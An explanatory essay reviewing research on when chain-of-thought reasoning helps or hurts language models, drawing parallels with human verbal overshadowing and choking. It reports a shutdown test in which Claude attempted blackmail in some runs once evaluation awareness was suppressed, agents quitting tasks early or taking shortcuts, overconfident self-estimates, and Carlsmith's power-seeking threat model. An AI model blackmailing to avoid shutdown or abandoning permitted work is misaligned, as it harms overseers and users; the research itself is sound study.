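A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers compare it with human verbal thinking because both put a problem into words, which works poorly for some problems.

Early models wrote out their reasoning only when a user asked them to think step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which do so without being asked. If describing a face harms people's memory of it because of the limits of language, rather than something peculiar to human brains, reasoning in words might harm these models' performance too.

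### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested language models on six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse. The models either answered directly or reasoned in words first. Reasoning first clearly worsened the models' performance on three of the tasks.

The first was the artificial-grammar task. In each problem, a model received 15 strings from one of 100 grammars and judged whether a new string was grammatical. Half of the new strings had one letter changed, which made them ungrammatical.

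In the face task, a model saw a computer-generated photograph and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces matched on seven features that are easy to name, such as hair colour and age group, so an ordinary description could not distinguish them.

In the third task, a model sorted ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback after each guess. It went through the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature gave the right category for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own number plate, so a model could succeed by remembering which plate went with which category.

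| Direct answer → after reasoning | Grammar (guessing: 50%) | Faces (guessing: 20%) | Passes needed to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

Four versions of Meta's Llama also lost about 2 to 9 percentage points on the grammars. Two weaker models did slightly worse on the faces when they reasoned, but they scored below chance with or without reasoning, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

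The largest gap on the grammars is between o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and GPT-4o answering directly. On a random subset of 440 problems, o1-preview got 57.7% right and GPT-4o got 94.0%. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell almost as low when it reasoned, so reasoning probably explains most of the gap, but the comparison cannot show how much.

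The vehicle task gives the best clue to what goes wrong. After reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. When it answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third pass, presumably because it matched each number plate with the record of earlier passes. With practice, the adults in Logan's research similarly stopped counting through the alphabet and remembered the answer. Reasoning no longer held the models back when the prompt included a firm instruction to match the plates, so the harm came from what they reasoned about rather than from reasoning itself.

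### Where models and people differ

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects or none. One task used pairs of statements such as "If it rains, the match is always off" and "It rained, but the match was not off". People who first explain how both could be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of sentences, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 63% to 59% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas models learn from a lot of text about it.

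In another task, the models were given two cups, one empty and one containing water. They had to judge how much water the empty cup would need for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle when tilted. People judge this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. The models chose from four marked levels and got between 31% and 42% right, with no reliable difference between answering directly and reasoning first. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning did no harm because the models had no experience of movement to draw on.

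The last task was choosing a flat. In the original study, people read 48 facts about four flats, with four seconds for each fact, and chose worse after deliberating than after being distracted. The models had more than six times as many facts, but all of them remained available. When one flat was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 95% of the time after reasoning and 81% without reasoning. When the best two were close, the figures were 62% and 50%. Reasoning helped GPT-4o only when the choice was easy, and Llama 3.1 70B often gave no answer after reasoning.

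These explanations are plausible, but they make the parallel with people hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some difference between people and models to explain a mismatch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that they removed the harmful part of a task when they adapted it.

They also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, none had as large an average loss from reasoning. Tasks that trip people up therefore seem a good place to look for tasks on which reasoning hurts models. However, the 50 results came from only six tasks, and the test treats them as independent, so it is weaker evidence about a seventh task than the 100,000 samples make it seem.

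These models all date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Even among them, the losses from reasoning varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing on the grammars and little on the faces, but it still learned the vehicles much more slowly when it reasoned.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many newer models let users switch reasoning on and off, so researchers can test the same model both ways instead of comparing two different models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used this to test an idea suggested by the grammar results. If reasoning interferes with associations a model has learned from statistical patterns, it should also weaken stereotypes learned the same way.

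In one experiment, models had to pair each word in a shuffled list, such as words about careers and families, with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. A score of 1 means that every pairing fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18, but it barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's (0.52 and 0.49). Reasoning also did not weaken the associations of words like "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to appear near words for bad things. So reasoning does not weaken all learned associations. Claude may have been applying its training against social bias, which would explain why only the stereotypes weakened.

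*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simple operations on letters, such as saying whether a string reads the same backwards. On that task, with four worked examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right without reasoning and 88.6% with it. With no examples, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. On four easy tasks, Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without reasoning.

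Nearly all of Qwen's extra errors when reasoning were palindromes it failed to recognize. With four examples, it missed about 37 of 400 palindromes without reasoning and 91 with it, but it almost never mistook another string for a palindrome in either mode. Witnesses who had described the robber also became more inclined to say no. Larni and colleagues caution that reasoning may not be the only cause, because switching modes also changes the prompt's format and the output's length.

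*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 commonsense questions that are easy for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a hired car to an office across the street. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Tang reports that it lowered GPT-5.4's score on physics puzzles by 26.7 points, and attributes such losses to overthinking. But each category has only five questions, so this result could easily mislead. Tang gives the number of runs inconsistently, but the percentages fit three runs per question, which would make the loss four answers out of 15.

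### Working out what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in language models with three sets of questions. The hardest set, HiToM, has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Anna thinks that Ben thinks the ball is, in stories where some characters lie. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B on this set from 55.8% to 48.1%, but raised that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 58.6% to 68.0%. With reasoning, both models did better on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states, but worse on ToMATO, which is based on conversations.

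OpenAI's o3 always reasons, but users can set its reasoning effort. On HiToM, it scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning breaks down on complex social problems.

The experiment's length limit may have caused part of this breakdown. Wherever they could, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a little over 8,000 characters at the English average of roughly four characters per token. The wrong answers of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so in many cases the model may have reached the limit before it answered. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its accuracy rose to 70.6%, higher than in either normal mode. This could mean that shorter reasoning works better, or only that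 forcing an answer prevents unfinished responses.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reasoning. Gong and colleagues also found that some reasoning was better than none in certain models. Asking DeepSeek-V3, which does not normally reason, to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

### Correct answers that models abandon

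A model that reasons at length may reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measured this by cutting each chain of thought after every step and making the model answer immediately. It then counted the questions on which the model answered correctly at some step but incorrectly at the end.

Qwen3 reached the correct answer but finished with a wrong one on 22.1% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It got 55.8% right, and would have got 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

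Nobody could stop a model at that point without already knowing the answer. Some of the abandoned answers must also have been lucky guesses. Suppose that a model has no idea and guesses afresh at three points between four options. It will be right at least once with probability

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 0.58

A model that guesses the right answer by luck and then abandons it would seem to have lost a solution, although it never solved the problem. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models working with pictures abandoned correct answers more often on open questions, where lucky guesses should be rarer, than on multiple-choice ones. This is a good argument that luck is not the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of the 22.1% is luck.

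The researchers also tried stopping once the answer had stayed the same for several steps, a rule that anyone could use. In the models that work with pictures, stopping after five unchanged steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two lowered it to 63.2%. So models do lose correct answers, but an unchanged answer is a poor sign that they should stop.

### Losses, gains and no difference

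Other comparisons confirm that the effect depends on the task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that reasoning helped sufficiently large models with most kinds of hard sentences. But it often hurt them on garden-path sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby slept", which readers at first take to mean that Anna dressed the baby.

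Turning reasoning on sometimes has almost no effect. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individuals would answer survey questions, and reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, with reasoning on or off.

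Switching reasoning off may not remove it entirely. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that, with reasoning off, models that have both modes still write longer answers than models never trained to reason, and use some phrases typical of reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that further training can increase this leakage, even when it uses only the non-reasoning mode. Comparisons between the modes may therefore understate both the benefits and the harm of reasoning.

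The benefits are largest for problems with many steps. The model reads the chain it has written so far before it produces each new word, so the chain can hold intermediate results, as paper does for someone doing long division. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, describes the performance of reasoning models in mathematics, coding and logic as exceptional. The table compares some of the gains with the losses. AIME is an American mathematics contest.

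| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% |
| Commonsense puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Nested beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 48.1% |
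| Palindromes, with four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The first four rows come from Caldarella and colleagues, so the same models that abandoned correct answers still gained a great deal from reasoning overall. The contest has only 30 problems, so its percentages are rough. Models trained to reason may also do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, which would exaggerate the gain. But the rise from 25% to 58% is probably too large for these errors to explain all of it.

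Reasoning can also make decisions more sensible. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that models make almost completely rational choices between gambles when they use a chain of thought. Without one, the models choose erratically and sometimes ignore the probabilities.

In coding, reasoning can reduce some errors while increasing others. *IndustryCode* (2026) tested ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 on industrial programming tasks. Reasoning cut the model's logic errors from 11.8% to 0.8%, but cases where it confused parts of the context rose from 1.9% to 29.2%.

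Long agent tasks require a model to plan, act and respond to the results over many steps, and developers now rely mainly on reasoning models for them. The success of these models is weaker evidence that reasoning helps than a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Hu and colleagues also describe agents whose plans grow more and more complicated while they fail to act. Still, the evidence suggests that verbal thought helps agents with most of the difficult work people want from them, so we shouldn't infer from the experiments on grammars and faces that capable agents work best without it.

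### Reasoning about a task and monitoring oneself

The losses resemble verbal overshadowing more than choking, because none of these experiments asked a model to attend to how it produces its answers. GPT-4o reasoned about a string of letters, just as the witness described the robber, whereas a golfer who watches her wrists attends to part of what produces the putt.

The mechanism is also probably closer to overshadowing than to choking. In Beilock and Carr's theory of choking, attention splits a practised movement into parts, but a chain of thought does not split the model's computation this way. The same network produces both the chain and the answer, and the chain only changes the network's input. In the vehicle task, the chain supplied a rule that was right for eight cases and wrong for two. A witness who writes that the robber had thin lips may be misled by that description in much the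 same way.

Even this parallel is loose. The witness has to remember a face, while the models still had the first photograph in their input. The human effect also depended heavily on the delays between the video, the description and the line-up, and the models' task had no such delays.

A chain of thought can include remarks about the model's own work, such as a note to check a calculation. Hu and colleagues report that such checks mostly confirm an answer the model has already reached and rarely change it. The checks also cover only the written steps, which may leave out something that decided the answer.

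To imitate the experiments on golfers, researchers would have to give a model a task it does well and have it report on its own processing as it works in one condition, and on something unrelated in another. If its performance dropped only when it reported on its own processing, that would look more like choking. Experimenters could check the golfers' reports by watching when the club stopped, but researchers would need to look inside the network to know whether a model's reports were true.

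## Evidence from inside AI models and from deployed agents

Researchers can look inside a network to test whether a model uses information that it does not report. Anthropic has done this with its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found the information that a model is ready to put into words, and what happened when they removed it.

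### Finding what a model is ready to say

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The last layer's activation determines the model's next token. Activations in earlier layers hold intermediate results, but nobody can read them directly. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the words an activation tends to make the model say.

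1. Take the activation at some layer, change it slightly, and calculate how the final activation changes at that token and at later ones. The result is a table of slopes, which mathematicians call a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in a thousand texts.
3. Multiply any new activation by the average table, then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the model is poised to say, now or later.

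Leaving out a rescaling step, this is

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

scores = W · J · h(layer)

where h is an activation and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores. The averaging matters because an activation can promote a word for reasons peculiar to one text. Suppose that a small change raises the later score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links the change to "spider" only.

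When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with the "ant" part, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, 70% of such swaps changed the answer to the one that matched the new word, so the words the lens finds are part of how the model reaches its answers.

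Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these words can account for. It makes up less than a tenth of the variation in activations, but the model's reports depend on it heavily. In one experiment, the model silently chose something, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the model's representation of each item into its J-space part and the rest, then replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another item's representation. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for equally large changes to the rest.

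### Skills that do not need it

A model can use the same fact with or without the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. It still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

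A test of line length gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so something in the network must track their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

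This resembles the case of the typists who could hit keys they could not place on a drawing, except that the model answered correctly when asked. But it still had the text in its input, so it may have counted the line again instead of reporting the count it used for line breaks.

To test what the model could do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest words in the J-space at every token, across a range of layers. They kept words that the model was about to produce, because removing those would have disrupted its output directly. They then tested the model on 14 tasks and compared it with an unmodified smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

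| Little or no loss | Fell well below the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Questions that need several steps |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding ciphers, writing sonnets |

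The model still wrote fluently, but in the heaviest version its accuracy on multi-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its performance on school mathematics dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps held results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities the model kept without the J-space. That is true of the multiple-choice questions but not of the trivia questions, which also ask for facts. Perhaps the model can recognise a right answer more easily than it can produce one when it lacks the J-space.

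Calling the surviving abilities automatic is also somewhat circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automaticity in a language model could be defined as independence from the J-space, and they admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need it. If they adopt that definition, automatic tasks survive by definition, so their survival is no longer a discovery. The swaps are better evidence because the researchers predicted that continuing a passage would not need the J-space and that naming the passage's language would.

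These experiments show no sign of the harm that explicit monitoring does to golfers. If the J-space interfered with practised skills, removing it should have improved some of them, but the model's scores stayed at or near their usual level. The results are weak evidence against such harm, because the model already did well on many of the tasks and nothing in them prompted it to monitor itself.

### Signs of self-monitoring

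Most of what the lens shows concerns the task, but some concerns the model's own work. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the J-space but not in the text. In another experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

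Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure. But the model hardly ever kept the concept out, so they could not check whether the words about failure disappear when it succeeds. The instruction not to think of something may be enough to bring up those words.

The evidence that models track their situation is stronger. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning said that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the words about testing from the J-space, its reasoning said this in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So the model had represented what kind of situation it was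 in, and this affected what it did, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the words were removed.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed global workspace theory, the neuroscientific theory that inspired this research. It holds that the brain's specialised systems work largely out of awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) distinguish two functions of such a workspace. The first is making information widely available for reasoning and report, which they think the J-space does. The second is self-monitoring, in which a system detects its errors and represents what it knows and doesn't know. They see only preliminary signs of this second function.

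They also cite earlier work by the same team at Anthropic, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. A model could therefore be badly wrong about its own steps, like the cyclists who misdescribe how they turn, and still represent that it is being tested.

The commentary also bears on whether self-monitoring could interfere with a task. The J-space can hold about 25 words, but these usually belong to only a few ideas. Models did somewhat worse at silent arithmetic when they also had to hold an unrelated concept in mind. If self-monitoring takes up the same space, it might interfere with difficult reasoning too. This would resemble the distraction account of choking more than explicit monitoring theory, because the harm would come from a lack of room. Nobody asked the models to monitor themselves during the arithmetic, so this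 is a guess.

Dehaene and Naccache are not entirely independent judges. Anthropic invited their commentary, and Dehaene used Claude to help with its first draft. They also discussed drafts of the research with the team and suggested some of its experiments. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and other researchers have started to use it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) calculates the slopes in four open models from three other developers, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the lens can predict the behaviour of a model built for such research. But applying the lens to another model is much easier than repeating the removal experiments. The results of those experiments come from a company testing its own products, and outsiders can't repeat them on Claude without access to its internals.

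### Agents that stop too early

The clearest complaint that an AI agent performs worse because it tracks itself comes from Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. The company had to rebuild Devin when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first Cognition had seen that was aware of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. As the window filled up, the model began to summarise its progress and hurry to finish.

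It also did this when it had plenty of room left, taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and reported that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left while giving very precise figures. The name describes a pattern of behaviour, which doesn't show that the model felt anything.

The company first told the model not to wrap up early, and repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt because reminders at the beginning were not enough. It then switched on a version with a context window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally.

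This trick did not make the model's estimate of its remaining space more accurate. After 150,000 tokens, the agent could use only 50,000 more, but an estimate based on a million-token window could have been as high as 850,000. The new error was probably harmless because Cognition had its own software for condensing long sessions, so the agent did not need an accurate estimate.

All this is one company's observation about its own product. Cognition gives no figures for how often the problem occurred or how much either remedy helped. It reports that the rebuilt Devin scored 12% better on its tests, but Cognition had also changed many other things, including the model.

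### A controlled test with a puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied context anxiety under controlled conditions. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could calculate how long a full answer had to be. They gave six models 270 puzzles each, with between 2 and 12 disks, and asked them to write out every move. Another language model then searched the models' reasoning for remarks that the answer would be too long to write.

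Some models often gave up with such a remark. This accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% by DeepSeek R1, but only 11% by Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had found so anxious. Answers with such remarks were correct less often, by 15 percentage points. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the equation

Y = α + βC + μ + γ + ε

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C indicates whether the reasoning contained a remark about length. The terms μ and γ adjust for the model and for the number of disks, α is a constant, and ε is chance variation. The estimate of β was −0.153.

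Igbinedion and colleagues write that every puzzle was well within the models' length limits, but their estimates of tokens per move don't support this for the Claude models.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed, other models (13 per move) | Tokens needed, Claude (25 per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 3,300 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13,300 | 25,600 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,200 | 102,400 |

The two Claude models could write at most 64,000 tokens. If these estimates are right, neither could have written out a 12-disk solution, and Sonnet 3.7, which refused nearly all the hardest puzzles, was right to refuse the 12-disk ones. (The researchers report that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, so 25 tokens per move may be too high.) The equation cannot correct for this, because it assumes that extra disks lower every model's accuracy equally. Part of the 15 points may therefore come from models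 correctly recognising a limit.

The researchers also showed models their own finished solutions and asked how many tokens they contained. Models that had remarked on length overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by about 19%. This fits the idea that models give up because they overestimate what a task needs, but estimating the length of a finished text is different from predicting how long a solution will be.

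Correct outputs that included a remark about length were 54% longer than those that didn't. This might mean that monitoring length distracts models and lengthens their reasoning, or only that longer reasoning has more chances to include such a remark. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, even the longest answers needed only about 7,000 tokens, so worry about length was always mistaken. Answers that contained it were again less accurate, but correct answers that contained it were shorter this time. The accuracy comparison did not adjust for grid size, and larger grids could cause both more worry and more mistakes.

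The remarks were hard to detect. On 50 samples of reasoning, three human judges agreed only moderately, and the automatic detector missed 20% of the cases they identified. Such errors are usually more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

### Tracking oneself, and tracking oneself badly

Tracking its remaining space might make an agent do worse in either of two ways. Tracking may do harm by itself, because it takes up tokens or attention that the task needs, just as a golfer who checks her wrists may putt badly even if she is right about them. Or the harm may come only from inaccurate tracking, which leads the agent to act on a false estimate, like a golfer who can hit the ball 180 metres but thinks she can hit it only 150, and so plays short of a pond she could have cleared.

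An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by giving agents the same tasks with different running counts of the tokens they have left.

| Count that the agent sees | If tracking itself does harm | If only inaccurate tracking does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Best, if the agent doesn't keep its own estimate | Depends on the agent's own estimate |
| Accurate | Worse than no count, even with plenty of room | As good as any other condition, or better |
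| Too low | Worse than no count | Stops early or takes shortcuts |
| Too high | Worse than no count | Does well until it runs out of room |

Another group should see an irrelevant number that changes just as often, because any extra text in the prompt might distract a model. Some tasks should also exceed the limit, because otherwise an agent that ignored its limit would look best.

Cognition's trick favours the second explanation, because the model stopped rushing when its window was a million tokens long, even though it could still track the window. However, Cognition did not measure how much the model tracked its window, and the model may have had less reason to do so when it appeared to have so much room.

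### Better tracking of budget and progress

An agent with accurate information about its token use and limit could work out which tasks it has room for. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude could write out the solution for 11 disks in about 51,000 tokens but would run out of space with 12. A model that needs 13 tokens per move and can write 60,000 tokens could manage 12 disks but not 13. A model that knew these figures would not abandon a puzzle it could finish or start one it couldn't. But neither Igbinedion and colleagues nor Cognition gave any model an accurate token count, so their work doesn't show how much one would help.

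Igbinedion and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to stop remarking on length. They collected correct solutions to puzzles with even numbers of disks, discarded those whose reasoning mentioned length, and trained the model on the remaining reasoning. They told it nothing about its limits. They then tested it on 30 puzzles for each of three odd numbers of disks.

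| Disks | Worried about length, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 29 → 29 of 30 |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 23 → 25 of 30 |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 1 → 2 of 30 |

Worry fell by about half, but the gains in accuracy could easily be chance. The comparison with a control model is more convincing. The control was trained on the same number of correct solutions, but without the filter, and solved only 14 of the 30 five-disk puzzles. Examples of worried reasoning therefore seem to have made the model worse, even though they all ended in the right answer. But the filter would have discarded more solutions from the models that worry most, so the two training sets may also have differed in style and in which models wrote them.

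The trained model also improved on small grids, from 1 correct answer out of 30 to 9. The control improved almost as much, to 7, so most of the gain came from practice on correct solutions in general. The researchers report that the trained model expressed less worry, which does not show whether its estimates became more accurate. A model that never mentioned its limits would have passed the same test but would be a poor choice for a task that was too long for it.

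Cognition came closer to testing accurate tracking when it examined how Sonnet 4.5 kept notes on its progress. The model wrote summaries to files without being asked, especially when its context window was nearly full. At times it used more tokens on these summaries than on the problem, which is a drawback even when the notes are accurate. The notes also left out important details, and Devin did worse when it relied on them instead of on Cognition's own session-recording system. Cognition gives no figures for this either, but the result suggests that the agent benefited from a record of its progress and was not yet good at keeping one.

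## Whether the human evidence shows that capable AI agents can lack self-knowledge

Devin did better when separate software kept its records, so an agent may be able to do good work while knowing little about itself. The evidence about human skill seems to point the same way, and someone could argue from it like this:

1. People at the peak of a skill often perform without explicit monitoring.
2. Explicit monitoring can make them perform worse.
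3. So being good at something does not require knowledge of one's own workings that one can report.
4. So a highly capable AI agent can lack such knowledge.
5. So a highly capable AI agent can lack strategic awareness.

### Why strategic awareness matters

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the worry that AI systems might permanently take control of the future from humanity. The worry concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make and carry out plans with strategic awareness. He calls a system strategically aware if the models of the world it plans with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and maintaining power over people and their environment.

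His rough test is whether such a system can say, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had access to more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system must also use this knowledge in its plans.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with faulty objectives usually has a reason to seek it. But the planner can act on that reason only if its model of the world represents how power would help. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, modeled only the board, so it could not have planned to prevent anyone from switching it off. If agents could do most valuable work with no more awareness than AlphaGo had, developers could avoid much of the danger. Carlsmith writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

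But he expects them to be useful. He thinks strategic awareness is close to a basic understanding of what is going on, which an agent needs to deal with people and notice ways of reaching its goal. Companies, armies and political campaigns will want agents that can recognise and use real sources of power. He adds that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its situation.

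But he also warns against inferring that an AI system will need some capability for a task because humans use it. He thinks such claims have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on, though people might have expected driving to require it.

This warning supports the five-step argument less than it seems to, because the argument is also an inference from how people work to what AI systems need, except that it starts from something people manage without. Anyone who takes the warning seriously should rely on evidence about AI systems instead.

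### How far each step holds

Experiments on typists and golfers suggest that experts often perform parts of a skill without monitoring them. The claim is weaker for whole performances, because many tour golfers use swing thoughts and, according to the theory of meshed control, strategy remains under conscious control.

Monitoring can also harm performance, at least when an experimenter tells an expert to watch one part of a practised movement. But a skilled typist who can't place the keys on a drawing of a keyboard shows that competence is possible without reportable knowledge, whether or not watching her fingers would slow her down.

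If an AI agent did worse whenever it monitored itself, training that rewarded only results would tend to remove the monitoring, which would be a reason to expect the agent to lack self-knowledge. No experiment has shown that self-monitoring makes AI agents do worse. When Anthropic's researchers removed from Claude's activations much of what it could report, its remaining skills stayed about the same or got worse.

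The third step is the best supported, because a few clear cases are enough to show that something is not required. Typists and fielders provide such cases for typing and catching, but they don't show whether someone could run a company in the same way.

The fourth step is also true, but the best evidence for it comes from AI and doesn't depend on studies of human experts. The small neural network that evolved to catch balls contained no statement of its strategy, and one Claude model's description of how it added numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

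The fifth step does not follow from the earlier ones. Those steps concern how an agent produces its actions, whereas strategic awareness concerns the world, including the facts that the agent runs on computers and that people can switch it off. A golfer's inability to describe her swing is not evidence that she doesn't know she is leading the tournament.

The fifth step may still be true for other reasons. AlphaGo lacked strategic awareness, so *some* highly capable systems can lack it. But to reassure people about safety, we would need the much stronger claim that agents able to do long, varied work in the real world will often lack this awareness. Experiments on putting have almost no bearing on that claim.

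### A stronger case from AI agents themselves

A defender of the conclusion could point out, without relying on the golfers, that capable AI agents often know little about their own *abilities*. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's probability of success, once before the work began, using the task and the existing code, and again after reading the finished solution.

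| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

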